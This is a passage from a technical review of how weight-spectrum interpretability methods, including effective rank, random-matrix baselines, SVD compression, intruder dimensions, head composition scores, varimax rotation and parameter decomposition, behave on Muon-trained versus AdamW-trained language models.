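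Weight decay alone can produce almost any rank. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports on small networks trained with AdamW at a fixed learning rate, with five runs per setting. Each network's first layer had 128 singular values.

| Weight decay | Average step at which the network grokked | Final effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 116 |
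| 0.3 or more | never | 1 |

In the first three rows, every run solved the task, and stronger weight decay went with higher final rank. At decay of 0.3 and above, the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at chance, so the lowest rank in the table comes from networks that learned nothing useful. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that in small networks trained with SGD, stable rank fell as weight decay rose, even when the networks still made many mistakes.

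Most of a fall in effective rank can come after a network begins to generalize. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), transformers learned a task with nested brackets, and the top singular values of their query matrices started out almost equal, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000, one run had a top value of 1.24 and a second value below 0.001. The gap was still small when the network began to generalize, and most of it opened later under continued weight decay. Runs without weight decay kept their top values close together. Someone who saw only the last checkpoint might conclude that the single dominant direction caused the network to generalize.

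For attention heads, the most relevant evidence is in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which measured the rank of query-key (QK) products instead of separate query and key matrices. Stronger weight decay lowered QK rank in Llama-2-style language models. One group of OLMo models had lower QK rank than others trained for less time and others trained for longer, and the paper suggests that the learning-rate schedule may be responsible. If a Muon run and an AdamW run also differ in weight decay or schedule, the difference in their QK ranks could come from that instead of the optimizer.

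Weight decay and the learning rate also interact. In a network that normalizes its activations, multiplying certain weights by a constant may leave the output unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) notes that weight decay still changes the effective learning rate of such weights, because it shrinks them, and a step of a given size changes the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one.

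The learning rate η and weight decay λ together determine how quickly the random initial weights decay, because each step multiplies their contribution by 1 − ηλ. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 86% of that contribution remains after 5,000 steps but only 5% after 100,000. Weights from a short run may therefore have high rank largely because much of the initial matrix remains, whichever optimizer trained them.

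Two optimizers can move the weights different distances even when each is tuned separately. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with tuned learning rates, Muon moved the weights 2.37 times as far as Adam did on mathematics, but only 0.80 times as far on commonsense reasoning. Rank curves from such a comparison should therefore be reported with the distance the weights moved.

### The random spectrum as a baseline

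Instead of summarizing a spectrum as one number, a researcher can compare all of it with the spectrum of a random matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* does this for BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. For an m × n matrix with m ≤ n and independent entries of standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that nearly all the singular values lie between

s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n))

In the published abstract, randomness is the ["zero information hypothesis"], so agreement with the law counts as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning.

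In one of BERT's feed-forward input matrices, the departures appeared at both ends of the spectrum, with some singular values above the upper edge and others below the lower edge. For each input singular vector, the researchers found the best-matching principal direction of the layer's activations. At both ends, some vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with their best match, compared with the roughly 0.12 that chance would give in 768 dimensions. Vectors from the middle of the spectrum matched much less well.

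The researchers tested whether the departures mattered by deleting singular values. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the values raised perplexity more than removing some of the tenths above it. Removing BERT's smallest values before fine-tuning it on a question-answering task had little effect, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. In Pythia's training checkpoints, large singular directions matched the activations after only 1,000 updates, while small ones in the feed-forward output matrix matched them much later.

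These late changes would barely show in a rank curve. In a random 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, deleting ten directions at the lower edge of the spectrum reduces the effective rank only from about 904 to 898. Unusually small singular values are also easier to detect in rectangular matrices, because a square random matrix already has singular values close to zero, so no value can fall below its lower edge.

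### Whether the random baseline suits Muon

At initialization, the Marchenko–Pastur law applies equally well whichever optimizer is then used for training. The law's main assumption, listed in *SETOL* (2025), is that the matrix entries are independent and share one well-behaved distribution. Muon's first update to a zero matrix already breaks this assumption, because Muon turns even a gradient of pure noise into a matrix with nearly equal singular values.

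The problem fades as noisy updates accumulate. Suppose a matrix is the sum of k independent random orthogonal matrices. For large matrices and k of at least 2, its largest singular value is 2√(k − 1)/√k times its root-mean-square singular value. This ratio is 1.41 for two updates, 1.90 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred, close to the value of 2 for a Gaussian matrix. Muon's momentum makes neighboring updates similar, so a real run needs more steps to get this close, but thousands should be enough. The law is therefore a reasonable model of the noise accumulated over a long Muon run.

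Looking for singular values beyond the range expected of a random matrix is a poor guide to what the model has learned. In the simple memory model of Wang and colleagues, a square matrix could store as many facts as it has dimensions, all with equal strength. Every singular value would then equal the root-mean-square value, which is well inside the random range, so the search would find nothing even though the matrix contained only learned facts. Comparing the full histogram with that of a random matrix would reveal the difference, because a random spectrum is spread out and this one isn't.

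Noise can also obscure learned directions. In a large square noise matrix whose singular values have a root mean square of one, the upper edge of those values is 2. Adding a single direction of strength θ produces a singular value above the edge only if θ is greater than one, and that value is then θ + 1/θ. A direction of strength 2 therefore shows up at 2.5. If the same energy is divided equally among five perpendicular directions, each has a strength of 0.89, and none produces a value above the edge. If Muon spreads learned structure across more directions of moderate strength, this test will tend to miss more of it.

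A lack of outliers is most easily mistaken for a lack of learning in the attention-output matrices. In Pythia and Llama, their singular values mostly stayed within the random range, and *Small Singular Values Matter* concludes that the matrices learned comparatively little. But these matrices accounted for a good part of Muon's advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a Muon-trained attention-output matrix could contribute a good deal to the model's performance even without outliers.

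Comparing singular vectors with activations is harder under Muon, because vectors with nearly equal singular values mix with one another. A principal direction of the activations could then lie entirely in the span of a group of these vectors without closely matching any one of them. Measuring how much of the direction lies in that span avoids this problem.

Other ways of setting the noise threshold have different weaknesses. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, and describes the resulting threshold as approximate. If Muon has put learned content in the middle of the spectrum, the median includes signal. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares the law with a randomized copy of the layer's weights, and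 treats outliers in that copy as signs of overfitting. Shuffling the entries destroys most patterns between them, so an outlier in the copy probably reflects a few very large entries or a non-zero average, and the absence of outliers there is not evidence that the original matrix is random.

*Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) measures noise from the differences between gradients on two halves of a batch. It applies the resulting noise edge to Muon's momentum, not its weights, and cautions that the edge separates signal from noise only approximately. For weights, a researcher could simulate a Muon run on pure noise by starting from the real initial matrix and applying orthogonalized updates from random gradients, with the run's own momentum, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Departures from the simulated spectrum would be better evidence of learning than departures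 from the Marchenko–Pastur law, although real gradient noise isn't equally strong in all directions.

### Readings that survive a change of optimizer

Rank curves are most reliable for comparing checkpoints within one run, because the definition of effective rank, the matrix shape and the starting point stay fixed. A change in the curve shows that the matrix has redistributed its energy among its singular values, but linking that change to learning requires first ruling out the training schedule as the cause. Yunis and colleagues saw an abrupt change midway through training their image classifier and attributed it to a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

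A gap in effective rank between two runs is informative when the runs are matched. Qu and colleagues' NanoChat models are such a pair, and the gap between them lasted throughout pretraining and extended to the feed-forward matrices. This is good evidence of an optimizer effect, although it can't show how each model uses the extra directions. Ruan and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, Muon's outputs have a higher effective rank than Adam's at every training loss below the starting value, so the gap there can't come from one optimizer being further along in training.

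Plots for language models should show effective rank against loss as well as against training steps. Dividing each curve by the effective rank of a random matrix of the same shape makes differently shaped matrices easier to compare, and zero-initialized matrices belong in a separate plot. Repeating the comparison at two or three weight decay values would show whether changing the optimizer affects effective rank more than changing the weight decay does.

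The absolute level of effective rank supports far fewer conclusions. If a Muon-trained model has an effective rank of 400 and an AdamW-trained model has one of 200, that is not evidence that the Muon-trained model memorizes more. In the routing task, the network that missed the common rule did have the higher rank, but its failure on unseen combinations, not its rank, showed that it had missed the rule. A drop in effective rank is more safely diagnosed as collapse if the matrix's norm and the model's accuracy have also fallen. Testing whether weights compress requires compressing them and measuring the loss.

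## Methods that rank, truncate or compare by singular value

Researchers also use singular values to summarize a weight matrix by its top directions, to find the strongest directions in the change made by fine-tuning, and to score how well one attention head's output matches another's input. When the spectrum is flatter, the summary needs more directions, the order of the fine-tuning directions is less informative, and the scores between heads fall in a narrower range. Only the first effect has been tested directly on Muon-trained models.

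### Keeping only the top directions

Replacing a matrix with its top k singular terms gives a relative squared error equal to the energy share of the omitted terms. For an n × n matrix, storing k terms takes 2nk numbers instead of n², so cutting storage by 40% leaves only 30% of the directions. The last three columns show how much energy remains in a large matrix with a flat spectrum, a matrix of random Gaussian entries, and a matrix whose singular values decay exponentially by a factor of 100 from first to last.

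| Numbers removed | Directions kept | Flat | Random Gaussian | Hundredfold decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 81% | 97% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 94% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 31% | 60% |

At width 768, keeping 90% of the energy takes 192 directions with the hundredfold decay and 692 with a flat spectrum. That second number is too many for a person to read, and a fixed rule such as "the top ten" covers much less of a flat matrix. Reporting the share of energy in the chosen directions is safer.

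Energy is only a rough guide to how much truncation harms a model, because it weights all input directions equally and real activations are not spread equally across them. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured the harm directly, by compressing 1.8-billion-parameter Llama-style models with three SVD-based methods and testing the results. ASVD adjusts the truncation for activation statistics, SVD-LLM also accounts for each layer's sensitivity, and Dobi-SVD optimizes the truncation on data. NuMuon is their variant of Muon with rank-limited updates. The table gives WikiText2 perplexity, where lower is better.

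| | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncompressed | 18.75 | 15.39 | 17.56 |
| ASVD, 40% compression | 718.71 | 1443.55 | 20.56 |
| SVD-LLM, 40% compression | 27.94 | 26.39 | 19.18 |
| Dobi-SVD, 40% compression | 28.83 | 20.44 | 18.63 |

With SVD-LLM, perplexity rises by 71% for the Muon model and 49% for the AdamW model, but with Dobi-SVD it rises by 33% for Muon and 54% for AdamW. These results therefore don't show that Muon's weights, which have flatter singular value spectra, are harder to compress at this rate. They also don't isolate the effect of truncation, because the methods' post-processing can include fine-tuning.

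Higher compression rates degrade performance much more. At 80% compression with Dobi-SVD, the perplexity of a Muon-trained Qwen3-0.6B rose from 19.20 to 50.31, and its average accuracy on downstream tasks fell from 46.8% to 33.3%. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this compressibility brittle.

NuMuon updates only the top k singular directions of the momentum by capping both the largest singular value of each update and the sum of its singular values. In the main experiments, k starts at full rank and gradually falls to 25% of that. Experiments on the smaller Qwen models compare the drawbacks of different choices of k.

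| Rank of the updates | Perplexity before compression | After 80% compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full (Muon) | 19.20 | 50.31 |
| 80% throughout | 19.31 | 43.70 |
| 25% throughout | 21.85 | 44.69 |
| 5% throughout | 29.13 | 31.93 |
| High at first, then 25% | 20.01 | 33.39 |

The 5% model loses little when compressed but performs poorly even before compression. Starting at a higher percentage and then dropping to 25% beats a constant 25% both before and after compression, which suggests that early training needs the extra directions. The 1.8-billion-parameter NuMuon model is worse than the Muon model before compression, and each of its training steps took about 18% longer.

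NuMuon looks promising for interpretability because its weights have fewer strong directions to read. Its updates to a key matrix also stayed closer to that matrix's top 64 directions than Muon's did. But compression tests only show that a few directions can reproduce a model's behavior, not that those directions are easier to understand. One could test that by repeating the token-list comparison with rotated directions on a NuMuon model and a Muon model.

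### What fine-tuning changed

Researchers can study how fine-tuning changed a weight matrix by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and computing the singular value decomposition of the difference, ΔW. Ranking the directions of ΔW by singular value is a much less meaningful guide to which changes matter most if the fine-tuning used Muon.

As in pretraining, directions that keep the same sign from step to step build up far more weight than random noise does. But they all grow at the same rate regardless of gradient size, so a change that mattered a great deal to the loss gets the same singular value as one that mattered slightly. After a single step, all the singular values of ΔW are nearly equal, so they don't distinguish even consistent directions from noise. This derivation is idealized, since real gradient directions drift during training.

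In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) applied rank-8 low-rank adapters (LoRA), in which ΔW is a product of two thin matrices, to the query and value matrices of RoBERTa-Base and LLaMA-3.2-1B. With Muon, all eight singular values of the product grew almost in parallel, and its effective rank stayed close to 8 in every layer. With AdamW, the larger singular values often grew faster than the rest.

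They also proved that nearly equal growth occurs in a simplified problem, where the product of two factors that start close to zero is trained to match a fixed target matrix. As in the earlier thought experiment with 20 targets, the strongest directions stay tied until late in training. Fine-tuning runs are usually short, so they are more likely than pretraining runs to stop before the ties break.

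How flat an adapter's spectrum becomes also depends on how developers apply Muon. The usual approach orthogonalizes the updates to the two factors separately, which doesn't orthogonalize the update to their product. Anson, Houghton and Milsom (2026), in *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters*, point out that orthogonalizing the product's update exactly is generally impossible, because one step can change a rank-r adapter by a matrix of rank at most 2r, while the orthogonalized gradient usually has full rank. Their approximation, sMuon, gave weight changes with a more uniform spectrum than orthogonalizing the factors' updates separately did. Comparing the spectra of adapters fine-tuned with Muon therefore requires knowing how it was applied.

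An optimizer that only partly equalizes the gradient's singular values might keep more of the ranking. *Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) raises these values to a power between 0 and 1 instead of setting them all to one. A power of one half reduces a hundredfold difference to tenfold. On billion-parameter models, the method improved perplexity and task performance after fine-tuning, which suggests the differences in size that Muon discards are useful when adapting a model.

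### When the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the pretraining optimizer

ΔW can also contain a lot that is unrelated to the new task. Qu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which had been pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. The model scored 61.7% on a standard test after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, even though Muon moved the weights much further. Muon also caused more forgetting. Average accuracy on commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 55.4% with Muon and to 56.8% with Adam. The top directions of Muon's ΔW therefore probably reflect some of this damage as well as what the model learned about mathematics.

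LoRA nearly removed the difference on mathematics, where both optimizers scored 59.6%. Muon's results got worse again at high adapter ranks. Qu and colleagues conclude that limiting how far fine-tuning can change the weights reduces the harm from the mismatch.

Both NanoChat models reached lower perplexity on WikiText-2 when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. The Muon-pretrained model's perplexity fell to 71.6% of its original value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam, while the Adam-pretrained model's fell to 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. Liu, Wang and Zhang also found, in GPT-2-small on three tasks, that the model forgot least for a given amount learned when the optimizer stayed the same.

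A much larger study supports only half of this. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, ran about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. AdamW was consistently better for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, but neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon-pretrained ones. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW-pretrained models also balanced learning and forgetting better, even though the Muon-pretrained models had started with lower loss. So matching the optimizers is not enough to make two weight differences comparable, and researchers should also report how much each model learned and forgot.

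One way to separate the effects of the task from those of the optimizer is to fine-tune the same model on the task with each optimizer and compare the leading subspaces of the two weight changes. Directions shared by both runs are better candidates for what the task required than directions found in only one.

### Intruder dimensions and false alarms

Another test looks for new directions in the fine-tuned matrix itself. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compare each of the fine-tuned matrix's top ten singular vectors with every singular vector of the original matrix. If a vector's highest cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold, they call it an *intruder dimension*. They found many intruders in LoRA-tuned LLaMA and RoBERTa models and almost none after full fine-tuning. Shrinking the intruders' singular values restored much of the lost pretraining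 performance with little loss of performance on the new task, so the directions this test finds do affect the model's performance.

The test assumes that the original singular vectors are well defined. If 20 of them have nearly equal singular values, a small change can mix them at random without adding anything new. The highest cosine similarity between a random mixture of 20 perpendicular vectors and any one of those vectors is typically about 0.49. For a mixture of 50, it is about 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the test would flag about half of the mixtures of 20 and nearly all of the mixtures of 50.

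An exactly flat matrix gives the extreme case. Suppose all the singular values are 1, and fine-tuning adds a rank-one change of strength θ in a direction unrelated to the existing map. In the simplest version, the affected part of the matrix is

[1 θ; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its larger singular value is (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. A change of strength 0.01 raises it only to 1.005, but that is enough to make a new top direction, and the test would almost certainly flag it. The direction does come from fine-tuning, but it is only half a percent stronger than all the others.

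Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, provide evidence on how close real matrices come to having many nearly equal top singular values. They use the original spectrum to predict how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears. Their estimate depends on how far above the largest singular value they evaluate a formula. For a synthetic spectrum with half its singular values within 0.5% of the top, varying that distance changed the estimate 23-fold, so there was no stable threshold. For five real language models, the median change was only 2.2- to 2.4-fold, and the prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers.

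The top gaps in these real models are still small. Xie and Alanwar planned to use Wedin's theorem to limit how far the top directions could rotate, but in all 9,840 of their layer scans the adapters were too strong relative to the gaps for the theorem to give a bound. This doesn't show that the directions rotated. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models, the top ten vectors nearly always kept a close match in the original matrix, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. False alarms from mixing therefore seem rare when existing models are fully fine-tuned.

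Muon would have two opposing effects here. Smaller gaps in a Muon-pretrained model should produce more false alarms. However, a Muon-trained adapter spreads its energy over more directions, so each one is weaker. When Xie and Alanwar spread an artificial update over 16 directions with the same total energy, intruders appeared only at about three times the strength. The net effect is unknown because they trained their own adapters with AdamW, and none of their base models is known to be Muon-trained.

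The test can distinguish mixing from novelty if it also computes 1/Σcos⁴, using the cosines between the flagged vector and all the original singular vectors. This is roughly the number of original vectors in the mixture. A random mixture of 20 neighbours gives about 7, while a vector unrelated to a basis of 4,096 gives about 1,400. A low number means that the vector is mostly a mixture of a few old directions. It is also worth checking how far the vector's singular value exceeds the next one, since an intruder in a matrix whose singular values are nearly equal may be new but unimportant.

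### Composition scores between heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced *composition scores* to measure whether a later head reads what an earlier head writes. If W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix and W₂ is the later head's OV or QK matrix (transposed when the connection runs through the queries), the score is

C = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a matrix's energy. Researchers use the score to find circuits such as induction, in which a head that attends to the previous token passes information to a later head that continues repeated sequences. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the scores between such heads over the course of training.

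Inserting the two SVDs shows what the score measures. Let pᵢ be the energy shares of W₂ and vᵢ its input directions, and let qⱼ be the energy shares of W₁ and uⱼ its output directions. Then

C² = Σᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼ(vᵢ·uⱼ)²

The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines, and strong directions count most. If both matrices have r equal non-zero singular values, every weight is 1/r², and

C = √(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r

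where the θs are the principal angles between the subspace that one head writes to and the one the other reads from. The score then measures only the overlap of two subspaces.

The chance level of C is the same for heads with flat and uneven spectra. Two unrelated directions in D dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/D, and the weights always sum to one, so C for unrelated heads is typically about 1/√D, or 0.036 for D = 768. But the scores of related heads depend heavily on the spectrum. The table assumes 64 non-zero singular values per head.

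| Relationship between the heads | Flat spectra | Half the energy in the top direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Top directions match, the rest are unrelated | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| All directions match in order | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The same single-direction channel scores 0.50 in uneven heads and 0.039 in flat ones. A cut-off that works in an AdamW-trained model could therefore miss every connection in a model with much flatter heads. The weakness in uneven heads is that the score barely changes when the other 63 directions also match.

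A score of 0.039 can still be significant. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives a formula for how much the overlap of random subspaces varies. For flat 64-dimensional heads, the formula puts almost all chance scores between 0.035 and 0.037. If each head had only one direction, 5% of chance scores would exceed 0.071. But the overlaps of real heads in GPT-2-small vary noticeably more than the formula predicts, so a baseline should come from other pairs of heads in the same model.

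Flat spectra also remove information about strength from the score. When two heads have uneven spectra, a high score means that the second reads most strongly from the directions the first writes to most strongly. When their spectra are flat, every direction counts equally, and one perfectly shared direction can give the same score as many slight overlaps. The largest singular value of W₂W₁, divided by the product of the largest singular values of W₁ and W₂, separates these cases better. For flat heads, this ratio is 1 when they share a direction exactly and about 0.55 when their subspaces are unrelated. Neither the score nor this ratio measures the heads' overall strength, since doubling all the weights leaves both unchanged.

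Losing the weighting by singular value may not hurt much in practice. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a measure of subspace overlap that ignores singular values identified the heads of a known GPT-2-small circuit better than composition scores did. Composition scores have an advantage over reading individual singular vectors because they depend only on the matrices, so they stay the same whichever basis one picks for singular vectors that share a singular value. The forum post *formalizing composition* argues that any measure of composition should have this property.

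These consequences for flat heads follow from algebra, and the evidence on circuits comes from models that predate Muon. Real Muon-trained heads should fall between the two columns of the table. To compare a Muon-trained model with an AdamW-trained one, a researcher could randomly rotate each earlier head's output directions in the residual stream and recompute the scores. They could then count how many real pairs score higher than the rotated ones. The rotation leaves every singular value unchanged, so the baseline reflects each model's spectra.

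## Methods that choose directions by data, sparsity or subspace

When a matrix's singular values are nearly equal, nothing in the matrix itself favors one set of directions over another. A researcher can instead choose directions using the inputs the model receives, a preference for sparse descriptions, or the network's design. Another option is to compare whole subspaces rather than individual directions. Most of these methods have no known tests on Muon-trained weights. The main exception is input-weighted SVD, which compression researchers have used to shrink Muon-trained models but not to interpret them.

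### Weighting a matrix by its inputs

An ordinary SVD treats all input directions as equally common. To correct for this, one records the vectors x that reach a matrix W on a sample of text, averages xxᵀ over them to get a matrix C, and decomposes WC^½ instead of W. *LatentLLM* (2025) derives this weighting from the error that a low-rank replacement W′ causes in the layer's output:

average of ‖Wx − W′x‖² = energy of (W − W′)C^½

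Truncating the SVD of WC^½ minimizes the right-hand side, and multiplying the result by C^(−½) gives the best replacement for W. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proves that any matrix S with SSᵀ = C can be used instead of C^½. The choice of S doesn't affect the singular values or the output directions, because both depend only on WCWᵀ.

A rotation shows what the weighting does. Take

W = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]

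Both singular values are one, so an SVD can return any two perpendicular input directions. Suppose the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. Then

WC^½ = [1.2 −0.8; 1.6 0.6]

The columns are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1, so the singular values are now 2 and 1. The leading input direction is the first axis, and the leading output direction is (0.6, 0.8). The leading term accounts for 80% of the output's energy. By Wedin's theorem, a change to W of size 0.01 can rotate the leading output direction by at most about 1.2 degrees.

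However, the interpretation now depends on the dataset. On text where the variances are 1 and 4, the leading output direction is (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the previous one. If the variances are equal, the directions are arbitrary again.

When W's singular values are nearly equal, a direction with a clear meaning may reflect the text more than the layer. If W is exactly orthogonal, the leading input directions are the principal components of the inputs, and W only determines where the layer sends them. For a head whose value weights have perpendicular unit rows, these directions are the principal components of the inputs after projection onto the subspace the head reads. Repeating the analysis with a random semi-orthogonal matrix in place of W would show how much of the meaning comes from the data alone.

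The mean of the inputs can also dominate the leading direction. If the inputs have a mean of length 10 and a variance of 1 in every direction, C is 101 along the mean and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so for a flat W the leading direction is the mean. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, subtract the mean before they weight the OV matrices of a small language model. They then measure how far the heads' read and write subspaces overlap, and can restrict the data to tokens on which a particular part of the key matrix matters. They use random matrices with the same weighting as a baseline for unrelated heads, because unrelated heads overlap more when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions.

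The compression experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues come closest to a test on Muon-trained weights. One method they used, SVD-LLM, applies this kind of weighting. After 40% compression with SVD-LLM, the Muon-trained 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 42.1% for the AdamW-trained one. With Dobi-SVD, the Muon-trained model scored higher, at 45.3% compared with 43.8%. Like the perplexity results described earlier, these scores don't consistently favor either optimizer.

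For a QK matrix M, the same idea requires weighting both sides and decomposing C_x^½ M C_y^½, where C_x describes the attending tokens and C_y the attended ones. Multiplying the left singular vectors by C_x^½ and the right ones by C_y^½ would also recover the original features from their whitened versions in Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's one-pair theorem.

Using data only to re-rank the ordinary singular directions is weaker than using it to choose the directions. Sanyal and colleagues' variance-based score, which re-ranks them, is useful for finding redundant layers. Removing low-scoring directions from the layers it flagged lowered F1, an accuracy measure, by at most 1.75 points, while truncating the same number of other layers in the same model lowered it by up to 50. But if the SVD mixes directions together, the score is computed on the mixtures. Suppose two directions both have a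 singular value of one, and the tokens' projections onto them are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1 on both the query and the key side. Their scores are 4 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, which gives an equally valid SVD, both scores are 2.5.

Labelled data can identify a direction without using the spectrum. Lee and colleagues applied their contrastive method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and found low-rank query-key subspaces for categories of words and for features that bind items together. They acknowledge that a human must decide what counts as a feature, and that the model's own features may be different. A linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, also takes its direction from labels. Ruan and colleagues trained probes at each layer of models pretrained with Muon and with Adam, and the margin for the correct class was wider across layers in the Muon models.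 Labelled properties are therefore at least as easy to read linearly in those models, although a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Rotating towards sparse directions

When several singular values are nearly equal, one can keep the subspace spanned by their singular vectors and look for the most readable basis within it. *Varimax*, a method from factor analysis, does this by maximizing the variance of the squared *loadings*, which are the entries of each direction. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) explains that this makes large loadings larger and small ones smaller. For perpendicular unit vectors, varimax is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the loadings' fourth powers.

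In the earlier example, a matrix stores the capitals of France, Japan and Egypt with equal strength. An SVD might return the output directions (Paris + Tokyo + Cairo)/√3, (Paris − Tokyo)/√2 and (Paris + Tokyo − 2 Cairo)/√6. The fourth powers of these directions' coordinates along the three cities add up to 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3. If each direction is a single city, the sum is 3, which is the maximum, so varimax recovers the individual facts, up to order and sign.

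The procedure for a weight matrix is short.

1. Choose a group of singular values that is well separated from the others.
2. Compute the loadings of the group's singular vectors on something meaningful, such as vocabulary tokens or a sample of activations.
3. Find the rotation that maximizes the varimax criterion.
4. Apply the same rotation to the group's input and output vectors.

The second step is necessary because a residual stream's coordinates usually have no meaning individually, so sparsity in them would be uninformative. The fourth step is exact only if the singular values are equal. Otherwise, it introduces terms that link one direction's input to another's output. With singular values of 1.02 and 0.98, these terms are at most 0.02, so the rotated pairs still describe the matrix almost perfectly.

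Rotation to sparse loadings can recover the true factors, despite its reputation for producing plausible but arbitrary results. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that varimax can do this if the factors are *leptokurtic*, meaning that they have more extreme values than a Gaussian variable, and that sparse factors satisfy this condition. A feature that is zero on 95% of tokens and ±1 on the rest has a kurtosis of 20, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. An equal mixture of two such independent features has a kurtosis of 11.5, so varimax can separate them. It cannot separate independent Gaussian features of equal variance, because they look the same after any rotation. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study how success also depends on the sample size and the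 number of factors. Varimax might therefore work on three nearly equal directions but fail on all 64 directions of a head.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies a related idea to individual neurons. Its method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector and learns rotations that give the vector's token scores high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out. A penalty keeps each result close to the original vector, since the search could otherwise settle on high-kurtosis directions unrelated to the neuron. ROTATE needs no input text and computes no SVD, so small gaps between singular values can't affect it. But it selects for lists with a few dominant tokens, so readable lists are weak evidence that it found what the neuron does. A stronger test would be to delete a direction and check whether the model's behavior changes as the list suggests.

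### Decomposing the parameters by use

*Parameter decomposition* methods also use sparsity. They split a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights, choosing the components so that only a few matter for any one input.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can determine directions that singular values can't. Suppose W is the identity matrix and every input lies along one of the two axes. Each input needs only one component if the components are the axes, but needs both if they are the axes rotated by 45 degrees. A preference for few active components therefore selects the axes, unlike the singular values, which are both one and so can't distinguish the two bases. As with varimax, this depends on the inputs being sparse, and neither basis would be better if the inputs were spread evenly around a circle.

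*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds on an earlier attribution-based method. That method uses gradients to estimate each component's importance for an input, keeps the top k and trains them to reproduce the network's output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the stochastic version is more practical because it uses rank-one components and learns how many each input needs.

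Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a complete small language model with *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which works as follows.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, U_cV_cᵀ, plus a small remainder. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and they needn't be perpendicular.
2. Train a separate network to predict, for each token, how necessary each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
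3. Weaken the pieces it marks as unnecessary, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and train the pieces to keep the model's output the same.
4. Penalize the number of necessary pieces, with an extra penalty for pieces that are necessary very often.

The damaging combinations matter because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both would then change nothing, but removing only one would have an effect, so neither is unnecessary.

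The target model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needed 205. Many had recognizable roles, such as a key piece that responds to the word "it". Giving VPD between half and four times the original number of pieces hardly changed how many it used, so it wasn't just splitting the same functions more finely.

Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed under a strong enough search for damaging combinations, with the divergence from the original output rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

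The pieces are not unique either. Across decompositions with different random seeds, the average cosine between a rank-one piece and its best match in another run was 0.28. Before training it was 0.01, so the runs share structure, but much less than we would expect if there were a single correct answer. A comparison between Muon and AdamW would need several seeds for each model to separate the optimizer's effect from this variation.

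VPD also needs careful tuning and far more computation than an SVD. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. It required several passes through the model at each step and a second, wider transformer to predict which pieces were necessary.

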